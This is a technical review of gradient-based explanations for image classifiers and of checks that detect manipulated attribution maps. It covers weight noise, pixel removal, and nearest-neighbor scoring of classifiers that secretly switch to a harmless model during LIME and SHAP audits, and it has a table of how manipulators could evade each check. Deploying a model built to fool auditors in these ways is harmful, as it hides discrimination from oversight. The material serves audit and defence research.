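Reference models may not expose an implanted gradient either, because independently trained networks can have unrelated normal parts. If there are m reference models and each normal part has length L, the average of these parts has a squared length of about L²/m. The normal part of another honest model is then at a squared distance of about L² + L²/m from that average. A drawing of length L that is unrelated to these parts is at the same distance, so comparing a model with the average would not distinguish the drawing from ordinary variation between networks. Comparing only the tangent parts would remove both that variation and the implant.

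### Weight noise and pixel removal

Small random changes to an input can sometimes reveal an adversarial example, so Heo and colleagues tested whether noise in the weights would reveal a manipulated model. They added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the weights of an ordinary ResNet50 and a ResNet50 manipulated so that its LRP maps highlighted the image frame. The accuracy of the two networks changed similarly, and the noise didn't radically change the share of fooled maps. They conclude that detecting or undoing the manipulation would not be simple, though the test covered only one architecture and one kind of fooling.

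A linear model gives the same result. Adding noise e to the weights changes the score from w · x to w · x + e · x. The change, e · x, doesn't depend on w, so the same noise changes the original and manipulated loan models' scores by the same amount. Noise proportional to each weight would distinguish the models. A 1 percent error in the manipulated model's tax weight of −1000 shifts the score by 2 for an applicant whose taxes are 0.2, but has no effect on the original model, where that weight is zero.

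Heo and colleagues also used pixel removal to check whether their manipulation had changed what the network relied on. They used 10,000 ImageNet images to test the original DenseNet121 and a version they had trained to hide the most important parts of its Grad-CAM maps.

Removing pixels in the order given by the original network's maps degraded the two networks' predictions almost equally, which suggests that both still relied on similar parts of the image. Removing pixels in the order given by the manipulated maps degraded both networks' predictions less than removing pixels at random did.

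An auditor without the original network could still compare removing pixels in the order given by the suspect map with removing them at random. If the map does worse than random, that is a strong reason to distrust it, whether or not anyone tampered with it. However, this was an easy case, because the manipulation was designed to move importance away from the original map's highest-ranked pixels. A manipulator might pass the test by highlighting most of the relevant object and hiding one sensitive detail. Images with missing pixels are also unrealistic, so a network could learn to recognize them and respond differently.

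### Detecting hidden switches in LIME and SHAP audits

Slack and colleagues built a classifier that uses a biased model on real inputs and a harmless one on the altered copies used by LIME and SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer look for the resulting inconsistency between the classifier's answers to the two kinds of input. Their auditor needs only the classifier's decisions and a separate sample of real data, not its weights or probabilities.

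For each input, the method finds the 15 nearest real data points and computes

s = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the largest distance to a neighbor with the same decision as the input, and d_other is the largest distance to a neighbor with a different decision. If no neighbor has the decision in question, the distance counts as infinite. The score s is therefore 1 if all the neighbors agree with the input and 0 if none do.

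The auditor computes these scores for real inputs and for the queries made by LIME or SHAP, then takes the difference between the areas under the two cumulative distributions, which amounts to the drop in average score from real inputs to queries. A large drop suggests that a different model is answering the queries.

| Dataset | LIME, honest model | LIME, hidden switch | SHAP, honest model | SHAP, hidden switch |
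|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 separates every attack from every honest model. For LIME, the threshold must be between 0.11 and 0.12. The standard deviations over ten trials were about 0.01 to 0.02, so one fixed threshold for LIME would probably lead to mistakes in repeated use. An auditor could set a threshold for each dataset by training an honest model on it, but that takes more data and work.

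Carmichael and Scheirer use the same score to repair explanations by discarding queries whose decisions look abnormal and generating new ones. In the COMPAS test with two harmless features, the rank correlation between LIME's feature ranking and the features the model used fell from 0.31 to 0.10 under the attack and returned to 0.31 with the defense. In one Communities and Crime test, however, the defense increased how often the sensitive feature ranked second but not how often it ranked first.

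A company that notices many similar queries in a row could switch to the harmless model for all of them. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest mixing queries about different people to avoid this. On COMPAS, about 1,000 queries were enough for a fairly stable detection score. They did not test a company that uses the switch only occasionally. In most of their tests, the harmless model used randomly generated features, so its decisions often conflicted with those at nearby real points. A harmless model that usually agrees with the biased one could be harder to detect.

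This method would not detect an implanted gradient that leaves all the decisions on LIME and SHAP queries unchanged.

### Comparing the checks

| Check | Access needed | What it can reveal | How a manipulator could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps in normal directions | Model outputs and an estimate of the normal directions | Unusually strong sensitivity | Keep the implant as long as the original normal part |
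| Switching one feature | Model outputs | A feature that affects decisions but gets no credit | Train the model to ignore artificial switches |
| Raw and projected maps | Gradients and an estimate of the tangent space | The same drawing in many normal parts | Use varied, realistic targets |
| Reference models | Decisions, explanations and inputs for training | Explanations outside the usual range | Keep the implant within that range |
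| Weight noise | Weights | Large weights that cancel, if the noise is proportional | Use a smaller implant |
| Pixel removal | Model outputs and the map | A map that ranks unimportant pixels first | Hide only a small detail |
| Nearest-neighbor consistency | Decisions and a sample of real data | A different model answering LIME and SHAP queries | Use the switch rarely, or choose a more similar harmless model |

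All of these checks depend on the inputs the auditor chooses, so they can miss a model with a hidden trigger. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019), for example, a sticker in the image triggers a false explanation that highlights the sticker.

Recent work on detection also covers deception that leaves the model unchanged. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies companies that choose the most favorable of several valid counterfactuals, such as one that doesn't mention a sensitive attribute. According to earlier work cited in the paper, no method can completely eliminate fairwashing in general.

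*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines how a company could slightly alter the dataset it submits for a fairness audit. The auditor can use standard statistical tests to compare the submitted sample with the original data distribution. A similar test for gradients would require an estimate of how much the gradient components perpendicular to the data manifold vary among honestly trained networks of the same architecture.

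## Are tangent-space gradients easier to interpret?

Projecting a gradient onto the tangent space removes an implanted picture. The map that remains isn't necessarily a good explanation, but Bordt and colleagues argue that it is a better one. They hypothesize that a gradient-based attribution is more "structured and explanatory" the larger its tangent fraction. A person can picture a small change along the data manifold, such as partly closing the gaps of a 3 so that it looks more like an 8, but would struggle to interpret an attribution that points off the manifold.

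Most of the evidence concerns whether the maps look "structured", rather than whether they are "explanatory", meaning that they show what the classifier relies on. A map can have either property without the other.

### Images with a computable tangent space

Bordt and colleagues tested the hypothesis on images made by decoders, whose derivatives give the tangent spaces. For handwritten digits, they decoded random codes into new images and trained the classifier on these. The new images needed labels, so the researchers first trained a labeling network to predict real digits' original labels from their codes and rebuilt images. It correctly labeled 96 percent of the test images. To avoid ambiguous digits, they kept each new image with a probability equal to the square of the labeling network's confidence.

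This design needs a decoder with a short code. Generators that produce realistic photographs often use codes with almost as many numbers as the image has pixels. If k = D, every vector has a tangent fraction of 1. For more complex images, the researchers therefore passed the real images through an autoencoder and used the slightly blurred reconstructions, keeping the original labels. They again computed the tangent space from the decoder's derivatives, but a code with thousands of numbers may include directions in which real images never vary.

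| Dataset | Source of the images | D | k | Chance level √(k/D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 (digits) | Generated | 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 |
| MNIST256 (the same digits, enlarged) | Generated | 65,536 | 10 | 0.012 |
| EMNIST128 (digits and letters) | Reconstructed | 16,384 | not given | not given |
| CIFAR10 | Reconstructed | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | Reconstructed | 57,344 | 7,168 | 0.35 |
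| Retinal photographs (diabetic retinopathy) | Reconstructed | 150,528 | 6,272 | 0.20 |

For the X-rays, Bordt and colleagues give a chance level of 0.20, but the dimensions they list give 0.35.

### Tangent fractions of four attribution methods

Bordt and colleagues compared the raw gradient with Integrated Gradients, input × gradient and SmoothGrad. They report that the raw gradient had the lowest average tangent fraction of the four methods on all six datasets, but was still above chance on each, though for the X-rays this depends on which chance level is correct. Input × gradient scored highest on MNIST32 and CIFAR10, and SmoothGrad scored highest on EMNIST128 and both medical datasets.

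The paper states that SmoothGrad beat the raw gradient everywhere, but a few lines later it states that SmoothGrad did not do so on MNIST32. The researchers repeated the MNIST32 experiment ten times, with a new autoencoder each time. The methods ranked in the same order in nine runs, and in the tenth no method seemed to improve on the raw gradient.

Input × gradient may have a higher tangent fraction for a reason unrelated to the classifier. If black pixels have the value 0, multiplying by the image removes the gradient in the background, where digits hardly vary. If a fifth of the pixels lie in or near the stroke and nearly all tangent directions are confined to them, a random vector confined to the same pixels has a tangent fraction of about √(10/205) ≈ 0.22, instead of 0.10. On MNIST32, input × gradient averaged 0.40 and the raw gradient 0.31, so this effect could explain the difference.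 Shuffling the gradient's components among the pixels before multiplying by the image would test this, and the tangent fraction of the result would be a fairer chance level for this method.

### The user study

Bordt and colleagues also asked 30 students, most without experience in machine learning, to compare pairs of maps. The students did not know the hypothesis and could answer that the two maps were similar. Each student made 10 comparisons for CIFAR10 and 40 for the digits.

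| Maps compared | Question | Chose the map with the lower fraction | Chose the map with the higher fraction | Remaining answers | Average tangent fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10: gradient and input × gradient | Which better highlights the object? | 36 | 217 | 47 | 0.27 and 0.43 |
| Digits: normal part and tangent part | Which is more structured? | 0 | 580 | 20 | 0 and 1 |
| Digits: two random attributions for one image | Which is more structured? | 143 | 315 | 142 | 0.32 and 0.38 |

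The preferences are clear. The pool had only 15 different CIFAR10 cases, so the 300 answers aren't independent, but a six-to-one majority would probably hold up under a stricter analysis.

The students' preferences are harder to determine. The instructions for the digit tasks showed randomly placed red and blue dots as an example of an unstructured image and a letter "A" as an example of a structured one. On the digit data, the normal parts look like scattered red and blue spots, and the tangent parts contain handwriting-like shapes. The 580 to 0 result therefore confirms that the two parts look very different, but the examples had nearly shown the students which one to call structured.

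The CIFAR10 task has two other problems. Input × gradient contains the image as a factor, so its map can resemble the object even if the gradient is random. The students were also asked about highlighting the object, but a classifier might recognize ships by the water around them. A correct map would then highlight the water, and the students would have had reason to reject it.

The comparison of two random attributions comes closest to testing the hypothesis, because neither map was projected. When students made a definite choice, they favored the map with the higher tangent fraction 69 percent of the time. However, the two maps could come from different methods, so students may have preferred input × gradient because the digit is visible in it, rather than because of its tangent fraction. Comparing maps from a single method would help distinguish these explanations.

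### Ranking pixels without looking at the classifier

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tests attributions without relying on human judgment. In every training and test image, the tester removes the pixels that the attribution ranks highest, then trains a new classifier on the damaged images and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall means the removed pixels carried more information about the class. Retraining ensures that the fall isn't simply due to the images looking unfamiliar.

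On MNIST32, input × gradient did best among the four attribution methods. But Bordt and colleagues found an even better ranking that uses only the tangent space. They treat pixel i as the unit vector eᵢ, which is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and rank the pixels by their tangent fractions:

‖Peᵢ‖ = √Pᵢᵢ

This number is large for pixels that can change while the image remains a digit, and near zero for corner pixels, which are always black. Removing the highest-ranked pixels removes the places where digits differ, leaving a new classifier little to learn from.

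Bordt and colleagues take this as a sign that the tangent space captures which features are important. But the formula doesn't include the classifier, so it gives the same ranking for a given image whatever the network, even an untrained one. That ranking beat all the methods that do use the network. ROAR must therefore be measuring where the data contain information about the class, which may not be the information a particular network uses. In the two-pixel example, both pixels score 0.71 whether the model is 3x₁ + x₂, 4x₂ or anything else.

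The researchers acknowledge that the ranking fails if the images contain objects unrelated to the label. Such objects vary too, so their pixels also get high scores.

### How much of the structure comes from the projection?

Bordt and colleagues' projected gradients often look plausible. In a gradient for a 3, for instance, the regions that would complete an 8 have negative values. But Bordt and colleagues also show that a random vector in the tangent space looks structured. On MNIST32, every projected gradient is a weighted sum of the decoder's derivatives with respect to its ten inputs. These derivatives depend only on the image, and the classifier determines only their weights, so even random weights produce smooth, digit-like shapes.

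The plots strengthen the impression because the researchers scale the tangent and normal parts to the same length before plotting them. With a tangent fraction of 0.31, this scaling makes the tangent part about three times as strong as in the original gradient and leaves the normal part almost unchanged.

Projected maps of unrelated models also resemble each other more than raw maps do, because they have fewer dimensions. The average absolute cosine similarity of two random vectors is about 0.025 in 1,024 dimensions, but 0.26 in ten. A similarity of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence of a connection between two raw gradients with 1,024 dimensions, but very weak evidence if they had been projected onto ten.

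Several controls could show how much the classifier contributes:

- **Another image's tangent space.** Project the gradient at one digit onto the tangent space at a different digit. If people find the result equally structured, the structure comes from the projection.
- **Random tangent vectors.** Show people a projected gradient next to a random vector from the same tangent space, and ask which better explains the prediction. If they choose at random, the projected gradient tells them nothing about the classifier.
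- **An untrained network.** Project the gradient of a network with random weights. The map should look less explanatory than that of the trained network.
- **A different task.** Train one network to name the digit and another to judge its slant. Their projected maps for the same image should be clearly less similar than those of two networks trained on the same task.
- **A known answer.** Add a small gray mark to the digits, and let its brightness alone determine the label. A good map has to highlight the mark rather than the digit.

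The mark's brightness should vary continuously. If the mark is either present or absent, its direction is normal to the manifold, as gender's is in the loan model, and projecting the gradient onto the tangent space would hide the only feature the classifier uses.

### Why alignment can't be sufficient

Bordt and colleagues consider alignment with the tangent space necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Random tangent vectors have a tangent fraction of 1 but are unrelated to the model, so an explanation must also pass checks of its connection to the model. One such check replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. If the attribution map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network has learned. Bordt and colleagues also wouldn't accept an attribution orthogonal to the tangent space as an explanation, even if the model responded strongly to it.

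The experiments don't establish that a gradient must align with the tangent space to be a useful explanation. The user study shows that people tend to find tangent maps more structured, but nobody tested whether a map with a low tangent fraction can still help a person understand a model. The loan model is a counterexample, because its original gradient correctly reveals the discrimination even though gender is a normal direction. The researchers' own curve along the edges of a cube is another, because the normal gradients there are correct explanations.

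The requirement is more convincing when a map is only meant to show how small, realistic changes would affect the score, because only the tangent part of the gradient is relevant to that.

### Gradients as slopes of a probability density

Srinivas and Fleuret offer a different account of why gradients look meaningful. They showed that any function of the input can be added to a classifier's scores, the same one to every score, without changing its probabilities. The predictions therefore don't explain why the gradients of ordinary networks look structured. They suspected that the scores also contain a model of what the images look like.

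Let gᵢ(x) be the score for class i. The softmax probabilities are the same as those of a model that assigns each combination of image and class the density

p(x, i) = exp(gᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant. For a fixed class, the slope of the log-density is then exactly the input gradient:

∇ log p(x | i) = ∇gᵢ(x)

The gradient therefore shows how to make the image more typical of class i, according to the density implied by the classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that the better this density matches the real distribution of images in each class, the more meaningful the gradients look.

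To test it, they changed the match on purpose. Score matching is a training method that minimizes the squared difference between the slopes of the implied and the real log-density. Nobody knows the real density, but integration by parts turns the average squared difference, up to a factor and a constant, into the average over the data of

trace(∇²gᵢ(x)) + ½‖∇gᵢ(x)‖²

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel. Minimizing it bends the score downward around real images, and the other term flattens the score there, so real images end up near peaks of the density. Computing the trace exactly takes a lot of computation, so the researchers estimated it by adding noise of size σ to the image, averaging the change in the score, and multiplying by 2/σ². They also penalized very large traces, because training otherwise collapsed.

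The researchers trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR100, a dataset of small photographs from 100 classes. One version maximized the trace instead, to make the match worse, and another only penalized the gradient's length. To measure the quality of the implied densities, they started from random images, changed them to raise one class's score, and checked how often an independently trained network recognized the intended class.

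| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Trace maximized | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient length penalized | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradients looked clearer with score matching or the length penalty, and noisiest with the trace maximized. The researchers also tested the gradients by replacing the pixels that each one ranked lowest with the image's mean value. Accuracy fell least for the networks with score matching or the length penalty and most for the network with the maximized trace.

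These results support the hypothesis, but they don't show that the density is the cause. The length penalty produced the most recognizable images even though it has no term designed to match the density. Score matching also penalizes the gradient's length, and most of the directions summed in its trace are normal to the data. Both methods could therefore make gradients look cleaner by changing their normal part, which ordinary training leaves undetermined. The ordinary network also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so a good match to the data density probably doesn't explain whatever structure its gradients have.

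Another result resembles the one from ROAR. Networks with score matching or the length penalty may tolerate damaged images better, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to replace in images for the ordinary network. The gradients of the networks with score matching or the length penalty predicted the ordinary network's behavior better than its own gradient did. Those gradients can't contain information about the ordinary network's particular weights, so they must reflect which pixels usually matter for such images.

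Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that input gradients describe the implied density and not necessarily how the classifier distinguishes the classes. They recommend not using gradients of the scores for explanation, or at least using them only for networks trained with score matching or the length penalty.

### How the two criteria are related

Under one assumption, a perfect match with the data's density makes the gradient tangent. Let π(x) be the point of the manifold nearest to x. Bordt and colleagues assume that the density of images in class i has the form

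p(x | i) = h(‖x − π(x)‖) · p_M(π(x) | i)

where p_M is the density along the manifold and h describes how the density depends on the distance from it. If the data fill a thin band evenly, h is constant within the band. A small step in a normal direction then changes neither factor, so the slope of log p has no normal part. If the classifier's implied density matches p, the same is true of its gradient.

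With Gaussian noise of size σ around the manifold, this still holds for points exactly on it. But at a noisy point, the gradient of log p has a component normal to the manifold, −(x − π(x))/σ², which points back to the manifold and has a typical length of √(D − k)/σ. For MNIST32-sized images with σ = 0.01, this length is about 3,200, so a classifier that matched the noisy density perfectly would have a gradient almost entirely normal to the manifold. It would satisfy Srinivas and Fleuret's criterion but fail that of Bordt and colleagues.

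Bordt and colleagues therefore propose comparing the classifier with log(p(x | i)/p(x)) instead. If h is the same for all classes, it cancels, and the gradient is tangent again. By Bayes' rule, the log-ratio equals log p(i | x) plus a constant, so the correction means explaining the log-probability of a class instead of its score.

The choice between score and log-probability matters even when the gradient is entirely tangent. Suppose images vary only in slant and brightness, both normally distributed with variance 1. The average slant is 1 in class A and −1 in class B, and the average brightness is 0 in both. For an image with slant 0 and brightness 3, a classifier that matches these densities has the score gradient (1, −3) for class A. Brightness makes up three quarters of this gradient by absolute value, although it doesn't help distinguish the classes. The gradient of the log-probability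 is (1, 0), which correctly includes only slant. The score gradient misrepresents how the classifier decides, even though it has a tangent fraction of 1 and matches the density perfectly.

### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* provides independent evidence that ordinary gradients are poorly aligned with the data. It reports average tangent fractions of about 0.15 and 0.18 for two face classifiers, only slightly above chance. In one series, fine-tuning with a reward for alignment raised the fraction from 0.175 to 0.253, 0.339 and 0.406, while test accuracy fell from 96.5 percent to 94.9, 93.8 and 91.8. Facial features became easier to recognize in the gradients as the fraction rose, as the hypothesis predicts, but the more readable gradients came from less accurate classifiers.

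Bordt and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients scored higher than the raw gradient on every dataset, but *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations* (Simpson, Costanza and colleagues, 2025) found that it tended to score lower. The 2025 paper used Bordt and colleagues' code on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 and FER2013, a set of facial expressions, with four common baselines: an all-zero image, the most distant image in the dataset, random pixel values and a noisy copy of the input. The advantage of Integrated Gradients therefore seems to depend on the baseline or other details of the setup.

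Simpson and colleagues also report that the common baselines fall significantly below the random level on CIFAR10, but they measure the squared tangent fraction and compare it with the random level for the unsquared fraction, √(k/D) ≈ 0.22. The random level for the squared fraction is k/D ≈ 0.05, so a baseline with a squared fraction of 0.1 would fall below 0.22 but still be at twice the level expected by chance.

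Their own method searches for the baseline that makes the normal part of the attribution as small as possible. In three example images, it raised the squared fraction from between 0.06 and 0.24 with the all-zero baseline to between 0.92 and 0.95. The resulting maps look clear, but such a high score is no longer evidence of a good explanation. If any image may serve as the baseline, one can choose a tangent vector t and a small number s, and set the baseline to

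x̄ᵢ = xᵢ − s · tᵢ / (∂g/∂xᵢ)

For a smooth model with no zero derivatives at x, the Integrated Gradients attribution is then approximately s · t. So even for an untrained network, we can choose a baseline that gives a tangent fraction near 1 and an attribution that shows any tangent picture we like. Simpson and colleagues didn't test their maps on users or check whether the maps reflect what the network uses.

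*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* nevertheless treats the question as settled and says the method ensures that explanations are meaningful to the user. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (2026) criticizes earlier methods that follow the manifold, including Zaher and colleagues', for ignoring how the classifier's scores vary, which can lead their paths through regions with noisy gradients. Its own method also builds paths from an autoencoder's codes, but aims to take the classifier into account.

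## Training methods that shrink the normal part of the gradient

Ordinary training leaves the normal part of the gradient undetermined because the loss contains only the network's outputs. One remedy is to put the gradient into the loss too:

C(g(x), y) + λ‖∇g(x)‖²

The penalty treats all directions alike, but it affects the two parts of the gradient differently. They are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up:

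λ‖∇g‖² = λ‖P∇g‖² + λ‖(I − P)∇g‖²

Shrinking the tangent part of the gradient makes the output change less from one realistic input to the next, which conflicts with fitting the labels. Shrinking the normal part avoids this conflict because it doesn't change any output on the data.

In the two-pixel example, where the output should be 4t when both pixels have the value t, write the weights as (s + d, s − d). The tangent part is then (s, s) and the normal part is (d, −d). If t² averages 1, the squared error plus the penalty is

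(2s − 4)² + λ(2s² + 2d²)

For any λ above 0, the best d is 0 and the best s is 4/(2 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the normal part disappears and the output becomes 3.81t instead of 4t, a small error. With λ = 2, the output is only 2t. The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so here the penalty is the same as weight decay.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this argument to explain why networks trained to resist small input changes have gradients that look more like recognizable objects. They concede that the argument isn't a rigorous proof. In a deep network, changing a weight usually affects both parts of the gradient, and a direction normal to a curved manifold at one image can be tangent to it at another. They therefore support the argument with experiments.

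### Two definitions of the same quantity

Srinivas and colleagues first define how strongly a model reacts to noise that leads off the manifold. Let u be random noise. A model is off-manifold robust at x to the degree ρ if

E[(g(x + (I − P)u) − g(x))²] / E[(g(x + u) − g(x))²] ≤ ρ

The numerator is the average squared change in output when only the normal part of the noise is added, and the denominator is the same average for the whole noise. The second definition concerns the gradient, which is aligned with the manifold to the degree ρ if

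‖(I − P)∇g(x)‖² / ‖∇g(x)‖² ≤ ρ

The left-hand side equals 1 minus the square of the tangent fraction. For small Gaussian noise, the two ratios are equal:

1. For a small step u, the output changes by about ∇g · u.
2. If the components of u are independent with mean 0 and variance σ², the average of (a · u)² is σ²‖a‖² for any fixed vector a. The denominator of the first ratio is therefore about σ²‖∇g‖².
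3. Since ∇g · (I − P)u = (I − P)∇g · u, the numerator is about σ²‖(I − P)∇g‖².
4. The factor σ² cancels, and the approximation becomes exact as σ goes to 0.

The proof requires only that the gradient isn't zero. It also shows that, for small noise, off-manifold robustness and the alignment of gradients with the data are the same property, so the robustness doesn't cause the alignment. We still need to explain why training produces this property.

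### ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks with four methods, each at a range of strengths:

- The gradient penalty adds λ‖∇g(x)‖² to the loss.
- The smoothness penalty adds λ times the average of ‖g(x + ε) − g(x)‖² over Gaussian noise ε. For very little noise, this is nearly the gradient penalty multiplied by the noise variance.
- Randomized smoothing trains the network on noisy copies of the images.
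- Adversarial training searches for the change of limited length that raises the loss most, then trains on the changed image.

None of these methods uses an estimate of the data manifold. The researchers needed one only for testing, and used an autoencoder to get a tangent space with k = 128. They moved images in random tangent or normal directions and measured how much the network's output changed.

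With little or no regularization, the networks were more sensitive to normal steps than to tangent ones. Stronger regularization steadily reduced sensitivity to normal steps, while sensitivity to tangent steps stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity to tangent steps fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it. This order is expected from the argument about the penalty, since shrinking the normal part interferes less with fitting the data.

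To judge whether the gradients looked meaningful, the researchers compared them with the score of a diffusion model. The score estimates ∇ log p(x), the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data, and the model's denoiser supplies it as

(denoised image − x) / σ²

They measured the resemblance with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two pictures produce in another network, AlexNet. As the regularization got stronger, the resemblance rose to a peak and then declined. It also rose for robust networks trained on ImageNet, and on a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet it declined again for the most strongly trained networks. The researchers distinguish three regimes based on these results.

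| Regime | Reaction to normal steps | Reaction to tangent steps | Accuracy | Resemblance to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Roughly as without regularization | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weak | Roughly as without regularization | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Weak | Low | Declining |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, which gives the true probability of each class. Nobody has that classifier for photographs, so the score is only a substitute for its gradient.

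Srinivas and Fleuret's earlier result also points to a weakness in this comparison. On CIFAR-10, the main comparison summed the gradients of all ten pre-softmax class scores. Adding the same function to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, but the function's gradient is counted ten times in the sum. Part of the resemblance may therefore come from a function that doesn't affect the predictions. Using a single class and a class-specific diffusion model gave similar results, but a shared function affects the single-class gradient too.

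### The length of the test steps

The definition of off-manifold robustness splits one noise vector into a tangent part and a normal part. With D = 3,072 and k = 128, the normal part is typically √(2944/128) ≈ 4.8 times as long as the tangent part. However, Srinivas and colleagues describe the perturbations in their experiments as having a fixed length. This suggests that their tangent and normal steps were equally long, in which case they measured something different from the ratio in the definition.

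A random step of length r within the tangent space changes the output by an average squared amount of about r²‖P∇g‖²/k. For a random normal step, the amount is about r²‖(I − P)∇g‖²/(D − k). The two amounts are equal when the tangent fraction is at the chance level for a randomly directed gradient, here √(128/3072) ≈ 0.20. Above that level, normal steps change the output less than tangent steps of the same length, even though up to about 96 percent of the gradient's squared length can still be normal. The two parts of the gradient are equally long only when a tangent step changes the output 4.8 times as much as a normal step of the same length.

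The experiment shows that robust training made the gradients better aligned with the data manifold than expected by chance, but not that they became mostly tangent to it. If the response to normal steps falls while the response to tangent steps stays the same, the tangent fraction rises regardless of step length.

By the same calculation, the unregularized networks' gradients would be aligned worse than chance, but Bordt and colleagues found that ordinary gradients were aligned better than chance on CIFAR10. The two studies used different networks and autoencoders, and Bordt and colleagues classified reconstructed images rather than originals. The test steps may also have been too long for the gradient to predict the change in output accurately.

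### Adversarial training on the generated digits

Measuring the tangent fraction directly avoids the problem of step length. Bordt and colleagues measured it on MNIST32, their set of generated digits with a known tangent space, for their standard classifier and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. At each step of adversarial training, they randomly set the maximum length of the change to the input to 1, 4 or 8 and took 100 small steps to find a harmful change within that limit.

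Adversarial training raised the average tangent fraction from 0.31 to 0.68. The normal part went from about three times as long as the tangent part to about 1.1 times as long, so it still made up slightly more than half of the gradient's squared length. Bordt and colleagues report that adversarial training also improved alignment on their other datasets.

The improvement fits the argument about the penalty. If the allowed change has a small length ε, the worst change raises the loss by about ε times the length of the loss gradient, so adversarial training works much like a penalty on the gradient's length. But a change of length 8 is not small, because a typical MNIST digit with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of only about 9. Such a change can nearly erase the digit.

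*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) appears to find much weaker alignment. It takes the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class and compares the main directions in which this set extends with those in which natural images vary. The agreement was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

But this result doesn't contradict the measurement on the digits, because the two sets of directions can agree poorly even when the gradients are well aligned. If a network's gradient is perfectly tangent to the manifold, steps in normal directions don't change its output, so the inputs it assigns to one class can extend far off the manifold. In the two-pixel example, the model 2x₁ + 2x₂ has a tangent gradient and gives the same output all along the normal direction (1, −1).

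Zaher and colleagues cite the link between robustness and alignment as a reason for using adversarially trained networks to measure distances in their 2026 counterfactual method. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested whether the link also runs the other way by training networks to have gradients that look meaningful. According to Srinivas and colleagues, Ganz and colleagues showed that this training can make a network more robust.

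### The signal manifold

A gradient can be entirely tangent to the data manifold and still highlight irrelevant features. In photographs of cats and dogs, the background varies from image to image, so changes to it are tangent to the manifold. If the background is unrelated to the label, a good explanation should leave it out. Srinivas and colleagues therefore argue that gradients should lie on a smaller surface, the signal manifold.

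A mask m(x), which is 1 for some pixels and 0 for the rest, separates the signal from the distractor. The pixels where the mask is 0 form the distractor, and their distribution must be the same for every class. Of all the masks that meet this condition, the definition uses the one that keeps the fewest pixels, and those pixels form the signal.

Their theorem states that the gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier lies on the signal manifold. By Bayes' rule, with equally common classes,

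∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) · ∇ log p(x | j)

Suppose the distractor pixels contribute the same vector d to ∇ log p(x | j) for every class j. The probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, so the average of these contributions weighted by p(j | x) is also d. Since ∇ log p(i | x) equals ∇ log p(x | i) minus the weighted average of ∇ log p(x | j) over all classes, the distractor contributes d − d = 0 to it.

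The definition of a distractor is too weak for this step, but the proof works if the distractor is also independent of the signal within each class, as an unrelated background would be. Suppose an image has two pixels, each bright or dark at random, and the label is whether they match. Either pixel on its own has the same distribution in both classes, so one of them counts as a distractor under the definition. Yet the best classifier needs both pixels, and with a little noise added to the data, its gradient is nonzero at both.

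The idea also applies to only some datasets. Srinivas and colleagues say that ordinary MNIST has no distractor, and neither do datasets with many diverse classes, where the background often gives a clue to the label. In these cases the signal manifold is the data manifold. A pixel mask also can't separate two properties of the same pixels, such as the slant and brightness of a digit. The researchers suggest that a definition based on subspaces instead of pixels could solve such problems.

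One experiment tested this idea on images that contain an MNIST digit and the letter "A", with the letter placed at random above or below the digit. It compared how noise on only the digit or only the letter affected a standard ResNet18 and an adversarially trained one. The standard network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained one.

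The result is consistent with both the signal manifold and the data manifold accounts, which predict more tolerance for noise on the letter than on the digit. The data manifold account predicts this because the "A" is the same in every image, so noise on it leads off the manifold, while noise on the digit is partly tangent to the manifold because digits vary. Varying the letter's slant or thickness in the training images would separate the two accounts. Realistic changes to the letter would then be tangent to the data manifold but still irrelevant to the label, and only the signal account predicts that a robust network should ignore them.

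### Penalizing the normal part directly

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, needed to control the normal part for a different purpose. A dataset often permits several ways of solving a task, such as recognizing a bird by its shape or by the sky behind it. To find these, they trained several models at once and added the squared cosine similarity between each pair of input gradients to the loss. This term pushes the gradients to be perpendicular, which was meant to make each model rely on different features.

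On its own, this term has a useless solution. In the two-pixel example, the models 4x₁ and 4x₂ have the gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are perpendicular, but they give the same output on all the data. In general, models can satisfy the condition through the normal parts of their gradients while making identical predictions. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second term, which they call the on-manifold loss:

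‖P∇g(x) − ∇g(x)‖² = ‖(I − P)∇g(x)‖²

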